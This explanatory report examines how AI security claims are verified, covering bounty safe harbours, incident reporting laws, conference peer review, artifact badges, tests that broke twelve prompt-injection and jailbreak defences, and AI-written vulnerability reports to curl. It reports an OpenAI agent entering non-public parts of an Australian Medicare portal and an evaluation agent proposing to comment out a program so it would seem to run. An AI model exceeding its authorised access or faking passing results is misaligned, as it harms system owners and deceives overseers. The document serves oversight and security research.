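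The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026), the bounty platform that hosts Anthropic's vulnerability form, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can choose to adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to take no legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop adds that they promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

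Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, examined ten measures in seven states and found no safe harbour for researchers in any of them. Four of the measures had become law. None of the ten punishes researchers, but Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to make their models refuse anything that looks like hacking, including requests from people with permission to test a system. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference. The companies were already refusing such requests before the laws existed. Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing the problem, because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation.

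### Cathedral and Anthropic

A safe harbour protects only researchers who follow the rules, so someone has to decide whether they did. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. In October 2026 the startup told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that the agents had entered through third-party software.

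Cathedral and Anthropic agree on much of what happened. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post, says that Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with its models, no code for its AI systems and no model weights. Anthropic also switched off the vulnerable software until the supplier confirmed a fix, so a third company knows whether the flaw was real.

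Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the finding means. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies and evidence of a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Each has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. The 12-hour figure also depends on when the count starts. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, 12 hours may be accurate for the successful route but misleading for the whole attempt.

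The dispute about conduct is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Anthropic's access logs and the transcripts of Cathedral's agents would probably show which account is more accurate, but neither company has published them.

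One outsider, Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he added that many companies struggle with this. His opinion is good support for the claim that the weakness mattered. It doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules, because Cathedral wrote the draft and may have left things out.

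Neither company appears to have asked a neutral party to rule on the rest. There is a small precedent from the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, where an independent panel settled disputes about participants' reports in a public test of an AI model. The participants had received a written statement of what the model was meant to do and which flaws were in scope. A bounty programme could appoint a similar panel in advance and give it access to both sides' records. Under the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose, a company would give up legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its rules, and without a panel the company would be the first to judge that evidence.

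### What a database entry proves

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Federation of American Scientists points out that both rely mainly on incidents that the media have already reported.

People can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database through a form with seven compulsory fields. Its editors decide whether the reports describe an alleged harm, or near miss, involving an AI system, and group articles about the same event under one number. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses software to collect and classify news articles. The checks in both are mostly about whether the articles describe something that belongs in the collection. The editors don't have the company's transcripts or the victim's logs, so they can't confirm what the system did or why.

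Organisations can submit their own incidents to MITRE's incident-sharing scheme, part of its ATLAS project on attacks against AI. The form's 53 fields cover technical details that newspapers rarely print. According to the FLARE-AI survey, MITRE shares reports with other organisations but has no route for publishing them. A participating company may therefore learn much more than it would from a news article, but outside researchers cannot check the submissions. A company's account of its own mistakes may also be incomplete, however detailed the form.

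An entry in either public collection is good evidence that someone made an allegation publicly, and its links are a useful starting point for checking it. The entry is much weaker evidence about the cause, and it can repeat a reporter's errors. For example, a database that relied on CyberScoop's opening sentence about the 2025 espionage campaign would have recorded targets as break-ins. The number of entries is also not a measure of how often incidents happen, since a collection built from the news could not have included Google's break-ins of May 2026 before September. A rise in entries may reflect more harm from AI or more attention from journalists.

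A newer project tries to collect events before they reach the news. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open source software, presented SAFE, a platform for sharing incidents and near misses across the industry (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Reports of near misses would be especially useful because journalists seldom hear about them, but companies would have to volunteer the information.

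### Reports required by law

Legislators have begun to require some reports. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers sets out the main deadlines of both in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices.

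| Law | Who must report | How fast | To whom | Who else sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Other officials, if the office passes it on. The public gets an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
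| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services | The public gets the office's annual report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
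| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Normally 15 days; ten after a death; two for the most disruptive incidents | The national market surveillance authority | No routine publication |

None of these laws gives outside researchers a right to read the original reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and an annual summary without names can't be compared with anyone's logs. Researchers can at least submit reports, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept them from the public as well as from developers.

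SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident excludes many flaws and incidents. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company and deletes a user's account could easily fall outside all of these categories. The researcher's chatbot phrasing almost certainly would, unless somebody had used it to cause serious harm.

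Congress is considering a shorter national deadline. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the proposed FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that the company has noticed and that meet the definition.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into non-public parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes the anger that followed.

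A reporting deadline would have shortened only one part of the delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline based on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch and on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had nothing to report for about eight weeks because it didn't discover the activity until mid-August, when it was going through old runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then took almost four more weeks to notify the agency responsible, Services Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and provide a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

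An incomplete account is a poor reason to delay telling a victim. The owner of a server needs only a date and the name of the affected system to start preserving logs, so early notice is useful even though first accounts do change, as Anthropic's did after July. Anthropic sent its first notices in July, three days after finding the break-ins.

The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it on 11 September. Services Australia informed the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to show that there were delays on the government's side too. OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay by contacting the cyber agency directly, but Services Australia also had no reliable way to recognise an urgent message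 about an AI agent.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since nobody has suggested that the breach injured anyone or came near the threshold for a catastrophe. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to inform the states that passed them, so a foreign agency whose server an AI agent has entered still depends largely on the developer choosing to tell it. Other laws can require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but they may not apply to this breach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

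The government also saw no sign that the model had reached personal records, but it disagreed with OpenAI about what else the model had done. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI described access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September. Unlike most readers of incident reports, they had their own evidence to compare with the company's. OpenAI should have a transcript of what its model did, and the Australian government has the server, though some of the logs may be gone after three months.

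## Peer review of AI security papers at academic conferences

Readers of an academic paper usually have only the authors' description of their experiments, whereas Australian investigators could compare OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach with evidence on their own server. Other specialists do, however, review the paper before publication. In computer security, much of this reviewing happens at four annual conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Acceptance at one of them shows that several experts found a paper sound, new and important enough to publish, but not that anyone outside the team repeated the experiments.

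### From submission to decision

The first deadline for papers for USENIX's 2027 conference was 25 August 2026. Under the conference's rules, the chairs can reject a paper without review if it is badly edited, off topic or contains invented references. AI papers must also matter to people who work on the security of computer systems, not only to people who study models. This requirement would apply, for example, to a paper on a defence against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email.

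The remaining papers go to the programme committee, the researchers who do the reviewing. The reviewers don't see the authors' names, so they should not favour a famous laboratory over an unknown one. In practice, authors may post a copy with their names on it online during the review, and the content of some papers reveals who wrote them, as with a paper about 481 million of Anthropic's own transcripts, which only Anthropic could write.

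Reviewers judge originality, relevance, rigour, correctness and clarity from a main text of up to 13 pages. Authors can add appendices of any length, but reviewers don't have to read them. The schedule called for early rejections on 6 October, a week in November for the remaining authors to answer their reviews (the *rebuttal*), and decisions on 3 December. The committee can accept a paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that a *shepherd*, usually one of the reviewers, approves final changes.

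The other conferences handle revisions differently. According to the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026), NDSS accepted 265 of 1,481 submissions, 142 of them only after major revisions that the reviewers reassessed. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, so its committee judges papers more or less as submitted. It publishes a *meta-review* of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors can publish a reply, and a shepherd removes concerns that their revisions have resolved. Meta-reviews are especially useful to outsiders because they record the experts' remaining doubts. USENIX's call for papers has no equivalent.

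Ethics review is separate from checking whether the results are right. USENIX required an ethics appendix for 2026 and made it optional for 2027, but reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds. IEEE S&P requires an ethics statement from every team and refers troubling papers to a research ethics committee, and NDSS has an ethics review board. IEEE S&P also expects authors who have found a vulnerability to disclose it by the rebuttal deadline, unless the chairs allow more time. This rule is meant to protect users, but it also helps check the finding, because the affected system's owner can dispute it before the paper appears.

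Reviewers can check whether the argument is coherent, whether the experiment could answer the question, whether someone has already answered it, and whether the data support the conclusions. They normally trust that the team ran the experiment as described, reported unfavourable runs as well as favourable ones, and copied the numbers correctly. A plausible fabricated table would probably pass review.

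Reviewers also reject true findings, so rejection is poor evidence that a vulnerability isn't real. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse, an IEEE S&P reviewer, explains that discovering an unknown vulnerability is not enough, because the paper also has to make a scientific contribution. The reviewer describes one exception, a paper that read rather like a technical write-up but reported vulnerabilities so serious that the committee accepted it anyway.

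### What the badges certify

USENIX requires authors to list their *artifacts* (the code, data and other materials behind the results) and to give reviewers anonymous access to them or explain why they can't. Reviewers may look at the artifacts, but a separate committee checks them systematically after acceptance, in a process called *artifact evaluation*, and awards up to three badges. The table takes its definitions from USENIX's *Badges* and IEEE S&P's *Accepted Artifacts*, its 2026 NDSS totals from the NDSS proceedings, and its 2026 IEEE S&P totals from secartifacts' *Results*.

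| Badge | What the evaluators confirm | NDSS 2026 | IEEE S&P 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can retrieve the artifacts from a permanent public archive | 112 | 56 |
| Functional | The artifacts are complete, documented and usable | 97 | 46 |
| Reproduced | The artifacts give the results claimed in the paper | 70 | 37 |

USENIX makes only the first check compulsory. Its 2026 rules did not count GitHub as a permanent archive. Its *Submission instructions* put the check before the deadline for final papers, so a paper that fails could lose its place. Evaluation is voluntary at IEEE S&P and NDSS, according to the NDSS *Artifact Evaluation* page. Authors submitted artifacts for 114 of the 265 NDSS papers in 2026, and evaluators reproduced the results of 26% of the 265. Most of the other 195 papers were never tested, because their authors didn't submit artifacts.

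Authors can keep sensitive artifacts private, such as interview transcripts or exploits for unfixed flaws, if the reviewers accept their reasons. The evaluators may still examine this material in confidence and award the two higher badges. Readers then get second-hand confirmation of a result they can't test themselves, much as they do when METR reads a company's private records.

At least two evaluators examine each USENIX artifact, and they can ask the authors for help when something doesn't install. A Reproduced badge means the code produced the paper's numbers under these fairly favourable conditions, and later researchers may have a harder time. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts that had earned the highest badge at two other conferences, PETS and ACSAC. ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can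 be hard to reuse* reports that the researchers found significant room for improvement.

Badges are still a big advance on what came before. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues published a study of 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 of the papers had artifacts. The team ran 46% of these, and only 20% of the code it tested gave the same results as the paper. If that means 20% of all 298, the team reproduced the results of about 60 papers, or 8% of the total. NDSS evaluators reproduced results for 61% of the artifacts they received in 2026, but the rates aren't directly comparable, because authors who volunteer for evaluation presumably expect to pass.

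### Can language models evaluate artifacts?

Olszewski's team spent more than eight person-years on its study, and volunteers do most artifact evaluation. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could take over some of the work, checking their results against the 2023 verdicts.

Their toolkit has three stages. In the first, a small model reads the paper and the instructions supplied with the code, and the researchers measure whether the model's internal state is closer to "easy to reproduce" or "difficult to reproduce". In the second, an AI agent tries to install and run the code inside an isolated container, reading each error message before deciding what to try next. The third uses the first stage's method to look for flaws in the experiment's design.

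Heye and colleagues report that the first two stages together classified 72% of 126 papers correctly. Always answering "won't run" would have been right 74% of the time, because 93 of the papers had code that didn't run when the human team followed the supplied instructions. The toolkit got nine of the other 33 working. In a larger test, the agent alone set up 23 of 82 runnable artifacts, or 28%.

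The first stage was supposed to save effort by screening out papers whose code clearly would not run. It passed 53 of the 56 papers whose code did run, which Heye and colleagues present as a strength, but it did so by passing nearly every paper. It rejected only six of 130, and the human team had run the code of three of those six.

The agent also reported success on 46 artifacts that the human team could not run from the instructions alone. Some of these successes may be genuine, since the agent was allowed to repair the artifacts. Others may resemble a case from the toolkit's development, in which the agent proposed commenting out an entire program, which would then have run without errors because it did nothing. Other failures came from code that needed a graphical desktop or special hardware, and in one experiment the agent couldn't use an interactive text editor.

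The third stage looks better, with F1 scores above 0.92 for seven kinds of design flaw. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) However, the researchers had only 30 papers with known answers and used ten of them to set up the method, so a few lucky guesses could have raised the scores considerably.

The agent used GPT-4o mini, and the other stages used a model with three billion parameters. Both are far weaker than current models, so 28% is a poor guide to what an agent could do now. The proposal to comment out the program is a more lasting concern, because a stronger agent could find subtler ways to make broken code appear to work. Someone would still have to check that the program had done what the paper described.

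### Nine pitfalls in 72 published papers

Code that runs correctly can still reproduce a badly designed experiment. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for design flaws in 72 peer-reviewed papers in which a language model was essential to the work. The papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Some used a model to find or repair vulnerabilities, and others studied attacks on the models themselves.

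Two of the team's 15 researchers independently assessed each paper and then discussed their differences. In the table, a paper counts as affected if they judged a pitfall to be fully present, partly present or likely.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data comes from the internet, and nobody has checked it for malicious content | 20 | 0 |
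| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data, and nobody validates the labels | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test material during training | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | The model learns from other models' output, which can degrade it | At least 10 | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on cues unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it is lost | 24 | 10 |
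| Prompt sensitivity | The result may depend on one fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors extend their conclusions to models they didn't test | 34 | 5 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall fully or partly present, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of the cases, or 41 of 261 judging by the individual counts. Papers on repairing and detecting vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls on average, and papers on fuzzing, which looks for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, had the fewest.

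These figures don't mean that all 72 papers are wrong. Model ambiguity accounts for almost a quarter of the cases, and a paper that omits a version number may still have a correct result. When model ambiguity is excluded, authors discussed about 21% of the cases, which is still low. Many of the other verdicts are also uncertain. In 27 of the 47 papers flagged for data leakage, the researchers had no direct evidence of it but thought it likely, typically because the test data had been public before the model's training ended.

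The assessors agreed only moderately at first. Their average kappa score was 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled most disagreements in pairs and took only 25 of 648 verdicts to a larger group. To avoid assigning blame, Evertz and colleagues don't say which paper had which pitfall, so readers can't look up the verdict on a paper they rely on, and the original authors can't publicly contest it.

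The low rate at which papers discuss their pitfalls is better evidence about peer review than the number of pitfalls. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid because few developers disclose what their models were trained on. But a reviewer can always ask for a sentence admitting the problem, and in most cases either no reviewer asked or the authors didn't comply.

The team ran four case studies to find out how much damage the pitfalls can do. To test data leakage, they trained models to recognise vulnerable code and deliberately added part of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on three standard datasets, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

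They then tested seven existing models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for leakage. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 developers' notes and 100 functions from PrimeVul, one of the datasets, and asked it to write the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. That suggests the verdict of "likely" was too harsh for some papers, although a model can learn from material that it can't recite.

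*Chasing Shadows* found that about half the vulnerable functions in three datasets are longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers it examined on detecting vulnerabilities had used at least one model that could take no more than that. In one real vulnerability from 2014, the faulty line comes after the cut-off, so these models would never process it. The paper gives the average share of functions over the limit as 49.3% in the text and 52.8% in a table, while the counts in the table give 50.5%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, but reviewers seldom look for such slips, and the paper went through review at NDSS. Truncation is less of a problem for new work because current models accept far longer inputs.

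To study model collapse, the researchers trained a small coding model on 50,000 samples of real Python code, then trained each new generation on the output of the last. Over ten generations, the code became steadily less predictable to the original model, and the results varied more. This is an extreme case, since developers who use AI-written training data usually mix it with other material.

### How a version number changes a result

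The fourth case study, on model ambiguity, shows how a missing detail can change a paper's headline result. Evertz and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study in which a language model detected hateful posts on X. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4. OpenAI offered several versions under that name or similar ones, so the researchers ran the same test on three of them.

The team's reported accuracy, precision and recall for each version imply that 37.5% of the test posts were hateful. Readers can therefore calculate how each version would classify 1,000 posts, of which 375 are hateful.

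| Version | Accuracy | Hateful posts found | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 308 | 67 | 46 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 154 | 221 | 7 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 231 | 144 | 31 |

A team using the first version could truthfully report that GPT-4 finds 82% of hateful posts, while a team running the same code on the same data with the second version would have to report that it misses most of them. Someone who tried to reproduce the first result with the second version might wrongly accuse the first team of error.

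The example somewhat overstates the effect a missing version number can have, because it partly compares different products. Elsewhere in the paper, Evertz and colleagues list the second version under GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 is a later model. They also note that better prompts might narrow the gap. Their tests of whether attackers could get a model to reveal a secret offer a cleaner comparison. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, released under the same name, revealed the secret in 4.6% and 16.1% of 1,000 attempts.

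Compression also matters for models that people can download. Developers often store a model's numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. One copy of the coding model CodeLlama revealed the secret in 18% of attempts at full precision and in 70% at the most heavily compressed setting. For a copy of Llama 2, the rate fell from 6% to 2%. If a paper leaves out the compression setting, readers therefore can't make up for it by assuming that compression always makes a model less secure.

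### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

The imaginary team's defence against prompt injection could avoid all nine pitfalls and earn all three badges without protecting anyone. Its paper would report how often a set of attacks succeeded, but real attackers can study the defence and change their methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attacks adapted in this way.

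Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. For most of the 12, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had typically used a fixed collection of old attacks, or general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used methods that adjusted to each defence, with plenty of computing power, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

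| Approach | Defence | Attack success found |
|---|---|---|
| Add or repeat instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter inputs or outputs with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
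| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Use a hidden test to expose an attack | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign gives the clearest before-and-after comparison, because its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. An artifact evaluator who reran their test would presumably have got about 2% again and could properly have awarded the Reproduced badge. That figure was accurate for the attacks tested but gave almost no information about how the defense would perform against an attacker who adapts. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks themselves and found success rates as low as 1%.

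USENIX Security accepted the paper on StruQ, and IEEE S&P accepted the one on Data Sentinel, despite the weaknesses in both defences. It would be unfair to expect the reviewers to have found these weaknesses, since they would have had to invent and run new attacks while reviewing many other papers. They could, however, have asked whether the authors had tried to defeat their own defence. Researchers had already repeatedly broken published defences for image-recognition systems in the previous decade, for much the same reason.

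A defence's developers could object that these conditions were too harsh. The attackers had large computing budgets, and against the filters they could see the detector's confidence score, which a real product might hide. Nasr and colleagues reply that a secure design shouldn't depend on the attacker lacking resources or knowledge, which is a standard principle in security. However, they didn't set out to measure how much work each attack took, so a company can't use the results to judge how much harder a defence makes an attack. They recommend filters as a limited part of a larger system, because filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

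The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested different defences on different benchmarks. Readers can't tell from PIGuard's 71%, for example, whether it is better than RPO. Surviving all these attacks would not prove a defence secure either. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the tests would only have failed to show that it is broken.

Researchers often use an AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but attacks can fool the judge as well as the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. On a subset of the tests, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while one of the automated methods succeeded 69% of the time. The team therefore advises authors to spend time attacking their own defences and to release them in a form that other people can easily try to break. The comparison between human and automated attacks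 is from 2025, and better models have since become available to automated attackers.

Later attempts to break a defence are much stronger evidence of whether it works than the original paper's acceptance, but conferences don't always publish them. For 2027, USENIX has stopped accepting replication papers. A re-test like that of Nasr and colleagues could still qualify as original research because it produced new results and a general lesson. A careful study that merely confirmed an earlier finding would be harder to get accepted, even though someone deciding whether to use the defence would want to know about it.

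### More papers and more AI

Reviewers have less time for each paper as submissions rise. The conference tracker MyHuiban, in *Información de la conferencia*, lists 522 submissions to USENIX Security in 2017 and 1,316 in 2021. NDSS 2026 had 1,481 submissions and 274 committee members. Two reviews per paper would total 2,962, or nearly 11 per member, and most papers that reached the second round received at least four. The Internet Society puts the maximum load at 22 reviews per member over the two submission rounds.

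The conferences have responded by limiting how many papers each author can submit. NDSS introduced a cap of six per round, IEEE S&P has the same limit, and USENIX allows seven. If an author registers a seventh paper at IEEE S&P, the chairs reject all seven, whereas USENIX keeps an author's first seven and drops the rest. These caps restrain only the most prolific authors, since someone could still submit 14 papers a year to USENIX alone, and they don't address growth in the number of people who each submit one or two.

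Both USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors use AI. USENIX holds authors responsible for everything the AI produces and treats fabricated references, claims or results as misconduct. Its organisers include an AI integrity chair, and it encourages authors to check their papers with the same open-source tools that the conference will use. IEEE S&P requires authors to disclose and justify their use of AI, and doesn't allow an AI to be listed as an author. Software can fairly easily catch a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. An invented measurement is much harder to catch, because the only sign may be that the authors' code gives a different number.

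AI could also help with reviewing, but a reviewer who pasted a submission into a commercial chatbot would probably break both conferences' confidentiality rules. Heye and colleagues suggest developing models for artifact evaluation that conferences can run on their own computers. They acknowledge that authors could hide instructions to the AI in a paper or its code, but they expect this to be rare and think human reviewers would limit the harm. A conference that relied on AI reviewers would need a defence against prompt injection, and the defence's published success rate would be weak evidence that it works.

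## How vulnerability reports produced by AI are verified

When a program's maintainers check a vulnerability report, they do the job of peer reviewers. If they wrongly reject it, the program stays vulnerable, whereas researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. In open source projects, which let anyone use and change their code, the people checking reports are often unpaid volunteers. AI has greatly increased the number of reports they have to check.

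The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has roughly thirty billion installations, in devices including phones and cars. Stenberg works on curl full-time because some companies pay for support, so the project is better off than many others.

### From a report to a CVE number

A maintainer usually starts by trying to reproduce the flaw, ideally by running the reporter's proof of concept on the current version. If the program misbehaves, it has a bug, but the bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker could gain something from it. curl's disclosure policy lists many faults that normally don't qualify, such as a crash caused by a malicious server, since that server could already do as much harm by stalling. The list also includes faults that appear only when a programmer uses curl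 in a way the documentation rules out. An AI model working without these rules can describe a bug accurately but wrongly call it a vulnerability.

The maintainers then rate the severity as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. A LOW flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger, while a CRITICAL one lets a remote attacker easily take over a typical system. curl's team refuses to use CVSS, the industry's numerical scoring system, because it thinks the scores often misjudge a flaw. Other organisations still publish CVSS scores for curl's flaws, so a severity score in a database may not be the maintainers' opinion.

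The team also has to recognise duplicates, which are more likely when many researchers run similar models on the same code. For a real flaw, it writes a fix, works out which versions are affected, drafts a public advisory and assigns a CVE number. curl can issue its own numbers, so a CVE from curl means the program's developers have accepted the flaw as real. Their refusal to issue one isn't final, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and someone else could assign the number.

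### False reports, then too many real ones

During 2025, curl received a growing number of AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The project ran a bug bounty, so anyone with a chatbot could send in plausible text and hope to be paid. In a talk covered by LWN, a free software news site, Stenberg listed the remedies he had tried. He added a question to the form about whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

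curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Less than two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving but that some of the junk had followed the project to its new inbox. In March curl went back to HackerOne, without the bounty, and the reports changed. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April. According to a summary of the same post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16%, and nearly all reports showed signs of AI.

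Closing the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but it doesn't explain why the number of good reports rose. Better models are the more likely explanation. In an informal poll, Stenberg found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel.

The improvement made the maintainers' work harder. Stenberg (2026) recorded in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. His forecast of curl's CVEs for the year rose from nearly 50 in April to at least 60 in May, and then to more than 70 in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. Only one of the flaws it published in 2026 up to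 October was rated HIGH, so most of this increase came from minor flaws.

### An illustration of the cost

The following figures are invented to show how the share of valid reports affects the workload. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports and spends half an hour checking each one, or 500 hours in total. If 5% are valid, it finds 50 real flaws, one for every 10 hours of checking. If 60% are valid, it finds 600, one for every 50 minutes. The last column adds four hours to fix and document each real flaw.

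| Valid reports | Real flaws | Checking time per real flaw | Total work, including fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 hours | 700 hours |
| 15% | 150 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1,100 hours |
| 60% | 600 | 50 minutes | 2,900 hours |

Checking becomes 12 times more efficient between the first row and the last, but the total work quadruples. Better reports help users if someone has time to deal with them. Half an hour may also be too little time to check a convincing report. In May, curl's team needed several hours to check five findings from an Anthropic model, four of which turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

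### How many flaws did Mythos Preview find?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Readers could check very few of them, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic was withholding the details of the rest. The paper acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify, and the researchers published hash commitments to some of the withheld material.

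Anthropic has since published two sets of figures on the progress of this checking. One is in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May on its programme to give selected organisations early access to the model. The other is on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 November, which also includes findings by other Claude models.

| | April 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
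| What the figures cover | High and critical flaws | Flaws in open source software that the model rated high or critical | Flaws of any severity in open source software |
| Found by the models | "Thousands" | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 198 reports | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | Not stated | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | Not stated | About 530 | 5,087 |
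| Known to be patched | Under 1% of all potential findings | 75 | 629 |

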